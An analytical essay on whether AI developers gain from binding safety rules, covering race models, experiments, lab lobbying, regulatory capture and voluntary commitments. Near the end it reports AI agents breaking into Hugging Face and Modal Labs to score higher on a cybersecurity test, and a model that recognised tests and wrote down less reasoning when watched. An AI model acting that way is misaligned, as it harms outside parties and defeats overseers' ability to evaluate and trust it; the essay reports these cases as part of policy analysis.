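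A rule that requires safety work but does not limit speed achieves much less. If every lab has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The racing labs offset part of the benefit by moving computing power from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. For the same reason, Gan doubts that the audits in the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, would slow the race. Requiring models to pass tests before release might do better, since testing takes time as well as money.

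### Whether more developers make it worse

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts the industry towards speed, and AI that matches humans across most tasks arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. In Gan's calculations, each new lab adds its own computing power, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

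Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose from reaching the goal. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why a company would warn that its product might be disastrous and ask for regulation, yet keep building it. In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

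The models differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. According to UChicago News, a firm that credibly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's main example, rivals don't react to a small amount of restraint and only partly match a large amount. Near the point where all the labs behave alike, rivals even speed up in response to restraint if the prize is small enough. We therefore can't determine from theory alone whether Anthropic's six-week delay would encourage its rivals to slow down or have no effect on them.

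They also disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, whether a given level of risky activity is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. The case for reducing the number of AI developers would therefore depend on particular assumptions about what they compete for. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, a policy Sacks would presumably oppose as regulatory capture.

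Labs could also end the race by immediately sharing all their findings about capabilities. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. He adds that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals could read them too.

### Penalties for everyone or only for those who promise

A uniform rule can make firms too cautious if the danger is small. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study a race in which a firm that skips precautions develops faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Suppose it develops 1.5 times as fast, and two careful firms earn an average of 50 per round each. These are approximate earnings at two levels of risk, ignoring the small profits along the way:

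| | 20% risk of setback | 50% risk of setback |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both firms careless | 60 each | 37.5 each |
| One careless firm | 120, rival 0 | 75, rival 0 |

At a 50 per cent risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty for carelessness could make both firms better off. At 20 per cent, both firms earn more by being careless, so the same penalty would make both worse off. Under Han and colleagues' formulas, private and joint interests conflict at this speed advantage when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. A regulator may not know the risk of a new technology well enough to tell whether it falls within that range.

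Han and colleagues propose letting firms choose whether to commit to taking precautions. Each firm can offer to commit before the race, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A firm that breaks its commitment is penalized by its rival or an outside institution, while a firm that never committed is free to take risks. Refusing still has a drawback, because some firms take precautions only if they have an agreement. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which firms tend to copy the more successful strategies. They report that these commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk. Where firms' incentives conflicted with the social benefit, the commitments also produced more safety than punishment alone did.

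This is a good argument for penalties that firms accept in advance, but a weaker one against mandates. In this model, a setback wipes out only the careless firm's gains. If it also killed people or destroyed the rival's business, a 20 per cent risk would be far too great to justify working 1.5 times as fast. The firms would then have no reason to sign enough pledges, because the victims have no say in the agreement. The pledges also need an enforcer, and if the rival has to punish violations, it slows itself down too.

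### People and language models in a simulated race

Models can show what firms would do if they calculated correctly, but people might behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had got furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them.

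Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, and a player who did lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

These rules strongly tempt players to cheat a little. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always choose safety get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, she wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even if the maximum risk is 90 per cent. If both always choose unsafe development at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, each can expect only about 27 points.

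Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players were not. A separate test of each player's willingness to take risks didn't predict unsafe choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. According to a figure caption, which is probably a mistake, unsafe choices were more common in the two higher-risk groups, but the sign of the test statistics, the regressions and the discussion all indicate that they were less common.

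The paper's main findings come from post hoc analysis. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest model, the effect of being ahead after a round in which both played safe was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out each player's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns may not be causal.

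Players who match their opponent's behaviour may be in something like an assurance game, or they may be retaliating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Either would suggest that a rule making safe behaviour visible could help, but the experiment tested neither such a rule nor fines. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the shared catastrophe that is central to the models of Fudenberg and Koh and Gan. Executives with boards, investors and years to plan may respond differently from strangers playing for about ten rounds.

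Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with seven language models and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but responded to its opponent differently from people.

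It isn't clear that the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Giving it the correct arithmetic for each choice raised its rate of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for AI executives, and we can learn very little from them about how the companies will behave.

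### What nobody has measured

All of these models can produce a case in which every developer gains from a common rule and none follows it alone. They can also produce cases in which the rule costs every firm money, or in which firms would hold back without it. Which case applies depends on numbers that nobody has measured:

- **The hazard.** In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms want a pacing law at 0.9 and oppose it at 0.3. No one has observed the kind of disaster in question, so any figure is a judgement.
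- **The speed of safety progress.** Researchers have no agreed unit for it, let alone one that they can compare with capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two players such as the US and China, also simply assumes a rate.
- **The value of a lead.** This is α and β in one model, and κ and π in another. Revenue and market shares after past releases would give some idea of it, but a decisive lead might be worth far more than any lead so far.
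- **The detection lag.** A company's rivals can see when it releases a model, but not when it first had one that capable.

The detection lag should be the easiest to measure, because each company knows when its own models reached a given level of capability. A law could require developers to report those dates to a regulator, which would show how long a breach could have stayed hidden. To shorten the lag, rivals or the regulator would have to learn about new capabilities in time to respond.

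## Do AI developers want to be bound?

Nobody has measured the hazard or the value of a lead, so nobody can calculate whether every developer would gain from a common rule. The companies' public statements are some evidence, since each company knows its costs and plans better than outsiders do. But a company can ask for a law that it doesn't expect to pass, or for one that would hurt its rivals more than itself, so its lobbying on actual bills is better evidence.

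### What the companies have asked for

Until 2026, Anthropic asked for little more than transparency. In June of that year, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. Anthropic, in a policy summary with the same title, also opposed any federal override of state safety laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the company's own framework.

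In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled the three steps he had proposed on 12 September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the US would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. His November outline for a law goes furthest on pace. According to UA.News, he considered either capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable or banning the training and deployment of models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He preferred the ban, with a regulator setting the thresholds.

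On 9 September, OpenAI called for a federal law setting mandatory safety requirements tied to what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to act before it adjourned and called for shared standards for when developers should slow down or stop.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer could exceed each limit only by showing that its safeguards were good enough. Part of their reasoning describes a prisoner's dilemma. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes them as saying that shared standards would spare cautious companies "a competitive disadvantage". Another part sounds more like an assurance game. NDTV Profit's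 *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

The memo would be more useful in the assurance game. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea, so the details may follow.

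Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan in July. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, he wants a body like FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it, the government would oversee it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. The plan could lead to a mandate, but he is not yet asking for that in it. In November he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

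Microsoft's position is the vaguest. VandeHei and Allen report that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business, told Axios "there is no path forward without regulation", but he didn't specify any obligations. The company had been more specific in May 2023, when it proposed government licences for developers of the most capable models.

These requests don't quite show that the companies prefer a common rule to no rule, because they may expect to be regulated anyway. The Next Web reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government restricted or delayed frontier models from Anthropic and then OpenAI over fears about cyberattacks. States are passing their own laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A company that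 would prefer no regulation might still ask for a predictable federal law if it expected something worse.

### Developers that disagree or have said little

The first condition fails if even one developer loses from a common rule. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. He was talking about pace, so Meta might still accept mandatory testing. The first condition could hold for a law that requires testing but fail for one that slows development.

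Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported the direction of Amodei's September essay and called Hassabis's plan "a good starting point". Neither remark commits xAI to much. Common Dreams judged Amodei's November proposal more detailed than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

It is harder to tell what Chinese developers would accept. Several of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but those commitments carry no penalties, so they aren't evidence of whether the developers would want a binding rule. Chinese developers would lose from other parts of Amodei's programme. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills that tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and to block remote access to data centres from China.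 The whole package therefore can't be a Pareto improvement for a group of firms that includes Chinese laboratories.

Smaller companies mostly fear having to follow rules written by larger ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let the incumbents shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That objection would apply even if the rules cost start-ups nothing.

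### What they did when there was a bill

California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether AI developers would accept binding rules. It would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that didn't comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments that narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

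The year before, OpenAI's leaders had called for international oversight of very powerful AI. But according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they had also warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that level. OpenAI could therefore say it opposed SB 1047 because the bill came too early.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation in September 2026, when it endorsed four California bills. Lehane admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills. Such a change of mind can be sincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same firm can oppose a pacing law when the hazard is low and support one when it is higher.

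OpenAI gave up fairly little by supporting those four bills, though. One would set up a process for approving independent assessors, another would regulate AI auditors, and a third would make companies that synthesise genes screen their orders. Only SB 1119, which covers children's use of companion chatbots, would directly require much of OpenAI. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor. OpenAI's support for state laws such as New York's RAISE Act is better evidence that it wants to be bound, because those laws bind frontier developers.

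Political spending is mixed too. In August 2025, Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million in commitments. It opposed strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman, who gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, later co-wrote the memo calling for limits on AI. Also in 2025, Meta set up a fund to support candidates opposed to heavy state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

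Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). What the lobbyists asked for became public in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that officials would have needed a judge's order, and that the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

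Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Charlie Bullock, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought that it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its treatment of auditors. He saw its main weaknesses in the regulator's powers to write new rules and to order an emergency shutdown. But he suggested that somebody who cared about safety might still want to limit those powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them.

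Anthropic partly backed down. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the new wording on state law would better match the intentions of the June framework (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He came close to admitting that the draft would have preempted more state law than Anthropic's public position allowed. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should be primarily a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

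### How a costly rule can pay

George Stigler gave the capture objection its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Governments can give firms advantages that firms can't easily get for themselves, such as barriers to new competitors. The firms have enough at stake to organise, while each customer loses too little to make opposing them worthwhile.

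Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs. It has to raise its rivals' costs by enough more. Take the two sellers from the earlier pollution example, who each earn 1,600 when an item costs 10 to make and the price is 130 minus total output. Suppose a safety rule adds 4 to A's cost per item and 14 to B's:

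| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost per item | 10 | 14 |
| B's cost per item | 10 | 24 |
| Price | 50 | 56 |
| A's profit | 1,600 | 1,764 |
| B's profit | 1,600 | 1,024 |

A earns 164 more because B cuts its output and the price rises. In this example, A gains whenever the rule raises B's costs by more than twice as much as A's, even if B stays in business and neither developer becomes safer.

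A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of making one more item, so it benefits large firms only if it drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. Suppose three such sellers each earn 900, but one is a newcomer that spends 500 of this renting equipment the others already own. If compliance costs each firm 450, the newcomer can no longer cover its costs and closes. The other two then earn 1,600 each, or 1,150 after paying for compliance, which is more than the 900 they earned before.

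Sacks's argument is about fixed costs. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that a large laboratory can spread them over a single family of models, but that the same system "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. As early as 2025, he had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear.

Regulation can be captured even when safety advocates are sincere. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, summarises his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that both liked laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists made the moral argument for the laws, which brought the bootleggers customers. Yandle holds that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporter. One of his examples is a US law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove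 sulphur from smoke, even if the plant could have met the clean-air goals by burning low-sulphur coal. The law eliminated the competitive advantage of companies that mined low-sulphur coal.

Yandle also observes that a firm that gets its own practices written into law has no new costs, while competitors that work differently have to change. This is a fair worry about Anthropic's proposals, which resemble its existing practices. Yandle prefers performance standards, which set a required result and let firms decide how to achieve it. But nobody can yet reliably measure whether a frontier model is safe enough, so legislators may have to require procedures such as tests and reports instead.

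### Whether size thresholds answer the objection

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that their proposed rules would leave small companies alone. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, and Lehane wants requirements for only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. A bank that adapts a small model for its own use would normally fall well outside these limits. If Congress kept them, the rules would not directly add to the cost of most of the custom models that Sacks mentions.

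But the newcomers that most threaten a large laboratory are those about to cross a threshold. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year for any developer with at least $500 million in revenue. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one with $500 million. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million gains $20 million in revenue and has to spend $50 million on compliance, so it might choose to stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger rival.

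An exemption can also hurt the companies it covers. McQuade and colleagues found that when buyers could tell regulated exporters from unregulated ones, the unregulated ones earned less. Hospitals and banks might similarly insist on models that had passed the official tests. A law could let exempt small developers apply for the same certificate, though they would still have to pay for it.

These problems are real, but they may be small compared with the other obstacles to competing at the frontier. For a company that already spends $1 billion a year on AI research, $50 million adds 5 per cent. Computing power is probably a much bigger barrier than the tests. Phasing in the obligations above the threshold would also make costs rise less abruptly.

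The economist Alex Tabarrok has a different reply, according to UA.News. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate about AI regulation is public and people are wary of the industry. The October draft weakens this argument, since Anthropic had shared it privately and the public saw it only because it leaked. But the leak also partly supports him, because critics read the text within days and the company agreed to change it.

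### Telling a shared gain from capture

If developers want a law because it would make all of them better off, they should be willing to pay for it in a way that doesn't burden small competitors more. There is moderate evidence that they are. Hassabis would have the industry pay for its regulator, and Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their auditors directly, whereas the large meat packers got taxpayers to pay for inspection. But Anthropic's framework scales fines to revenue, which doesn't reduce the fixed cost of compliance that weighs more on small developers. A levy of 0.1 per cent of AI revenue to fund the tests would cost a company with $500 million in AI revenue $500,000, and one with $50 billion $50 million. If the large laboratories supported such a levy, that would be good evidence against regulatory capture.

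Share prices might also help distinguish the two explanations. The National reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the day of Amodei's November essay, less than two weeks after the company went public. The rise fits both explanations, and AI shares were volatile at the time. Smaller rivals' share prices would be more informative, though few of these companies are listed. A law that benefits every developer should raise those prices, while one that raises rivals' costs should lower them.

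A better test is whether a company supports the clauses that bind it most. Amodei supports some of them. Anthropic already keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so having to rely on an older model would be a real burden. thezvi also quotes Amodei rejecting the idea that obeying the new law should protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own benefit would have asked for that protection.

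The details of the waiting period could change this, though. A wait that applied only to a model more capable than any other would slow the leader and let everyone else catch up. If every model above a fixed level had to wait, followers would be delayed too, and the leader could keep its advantage. A leading developer that supported only the second version would be harder to believe.

Anthropic's October draft did worse on this test, because it made the power to stop a model difficult to use. It doesn't fit Sacks's account very well either, since a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want demanding rules and a strong regulator. The draft came much closer to what a company would want if it were trying to protect itself, which is weak rules that override stronger state laws. Bullock's explanation, distrust of the president, also fits. The chip bills that Amodei supports impose no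 comparable burden on Anthropic and would hold back its Chinese rivals, though he has also argued for export controls on national security grounds.

OpenAI's record on the same test is also mixed. Lehane wants to require companies to notify any organisation whose security their models break through during development or testing. This duty would have applied to OpenAI, whose own agents had broken into the AI repository Hugging Face that summer. But the November memo left out enforcement, the part of a common limit that would bind OpenAI most.

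Acting before the law requires it is a less reliable sign of sincere concern than supporting demanding clauses. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause in September suggest that their concern is sincere, since both gave up some time to their rivals. But adopting a practice early also reduces what a company will have to spend when the practice becomes compulsory. Early action can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors became much more interested in those practices once candidates told them so.

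A company that hasn't acted early may still want the law. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Hassabis was among those calling for common rules. Both a firm caught in a prisoner's dilemma and one only pretending to want a law would behave this way, so Google's behavior is very weak evidence of whether it wants one.

Anthropic's revised bill should be more informative than another essay. If the company fears that a hostile president would abuse the power to halt a model, it could propose that the regulator act first and a judge review the order within days. That would protect Anthropic from a political vendetta while still letting the government stop its models quickly.

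## How far voluntary commitments have held

AI developers made public promises about safety for years before they asked Congress for binding rules. If those promises had kept every developer careful, there would be little need for a mandate. Anthropic's promise to pause is the most informative, because the company dropped it and explained why.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. If its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. The promise didn't depend on what other developers did, but Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals weren't keeping to similar commitments.

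Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened, so it dropped the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. This is some evidence for the second condition, that each firm is tempted to defect or fears that others will, though a company that simply wanted to move faster could give the same reason.

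According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This was becoming a practical problem. Two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admits in the version history on its website that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

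An appendix to version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with three narrower ones:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
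| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly meant able to double the pace of AI progress, though Anthropic has since revised the definition. The first promise is fairly easy to keep, because a company with a long lead can wait without losing its place. The second promise is the strategy of a firm in an assurance game. The table includes no promise to pause in a close race where at least one rival is careless. A common rule would matter most in such a race, and developers may already be in one, since Amodei says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

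Anthropic can still pause in a close race, but the decision is entirely its own. In April 2026 it clarified that it was free to pause, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover.

It would also be hard for outsiders to tell if Anthropic broke its promise to delay. The company decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and it expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. About once a year it hires an outside reviewer to check that it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's auditors had a similar limit. Anthropic's employees can see more, and they can report violations anonymously. But in July the company stopped showing its unredacted risk reports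 to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 people. It made this change for security reasons, but fewer employees could now notice a problem.

Anthropic has mostly changed its commitments openly rather than breaking them in secret. In 2024 it published a list of its own lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques out of some evaluations. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

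A more serious example involves Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Anthropic later pointed out that it had published capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which it hadn't published. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

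Openly weakening a safety policy is more honest than secretly breaking it, and legally safer for the developer. A developer that claims to follow a policy while ignoring it might be sued for deceiving its customers, but one that announces a weaker policy probably would not be. But the two may be equally bad for a rival deciding whether to rely on the developer's commitment.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

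OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards it applies to its most dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's. The clause drew immediate criticism, according to Fortune (2025). In 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

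OpenAI's clause is easier to monitor than Anthropic's because everyone can see when a rival releases a model, and OpenAI has promised to say so if it relaxes its requirements in response. But the conditions protect the public least when the rival's model is most dangerous. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from that model, a second model offering the same help adds less risk, so OpenAI could more easily conclude that relaxing its safeguards does little harm. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival doesn't guarantee much either. If the rival blocks 20 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 90 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 30 per cent and still be more protective.

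OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful, well-intentioned project is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, the company will stop competing with it and help it instead. Keeping this promise would end a race, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the promise would apply only when AGI was close and OpenAI had the most to give up.

Both companies admitted in writing that their precautions depend on what their rivals do. This is better evidence for the second condition than a speech about competitive pressure, because the admission was embarrassing and didn't help win a law that would bind others. It doesn't show which game they are in, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would write such a clause, and so would a firm that distrusted its rivals in an assurance game.

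The temptation to break voluntary commitments may also be growing. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that a company pausing for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival had automated all of its AI research, it might do several months' work during the same pause, and the gap would keep widening. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work.

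### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had accepted eight commitments negotiated by the Biden administration in 2023. The study turned each commitment into specific criteria and checked them against what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

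A zero for security may not mean that a company had none. The scores depend on disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but kept the details private, for which there are good reasons, would score badly. The study also has no comparison group. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but nearly every large US developer accepted the White House commitments, so the scores can't show whether signing changed what anyone did.

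At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the twelve would have scored 52 per cent.

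These scores measure the quality of the written promises, not whether the companies kept them. A company that ignores an ambitious document can outscore one that follows a modest document exactly. The criteria may also be too demanding for a young industry, since nobody can yet estimate the risk from a frontier model the way engineers estimate the risk of a reactor failing. Both studies predate the events of 2026, including the change to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic now writes that it cannot unilaterally commit to its recommendations for industry-wide safety, which is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks a company can't contain.

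### Pauses that no law required

The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves comes from 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI paused training again in September, and Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

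OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue, but each time it was responding to trouble with its own systems. A company whose agents have just attacked strangers has selfish reasons to stop, including lawsuits, investigations and customers who might leave. The prospect of a lawsuit works like the fine in the two-firm example. Such a pause is compatible with the second condition, because that condition concerns dangers a company can ignore with little harm to itself.

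The pause over Astra also ended before doubts about the model's safety were resolved. According to 80,000 Hours, the outside testers found that the model could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

Anthropic's delay is harder to dismiss because, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January and assigned more than 100 extra employees to safety work. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the delay may last longer if that work isn't finished. Anthropic also postponed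 some product launches and delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further. It is trying out the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can be used to help improve future ones.

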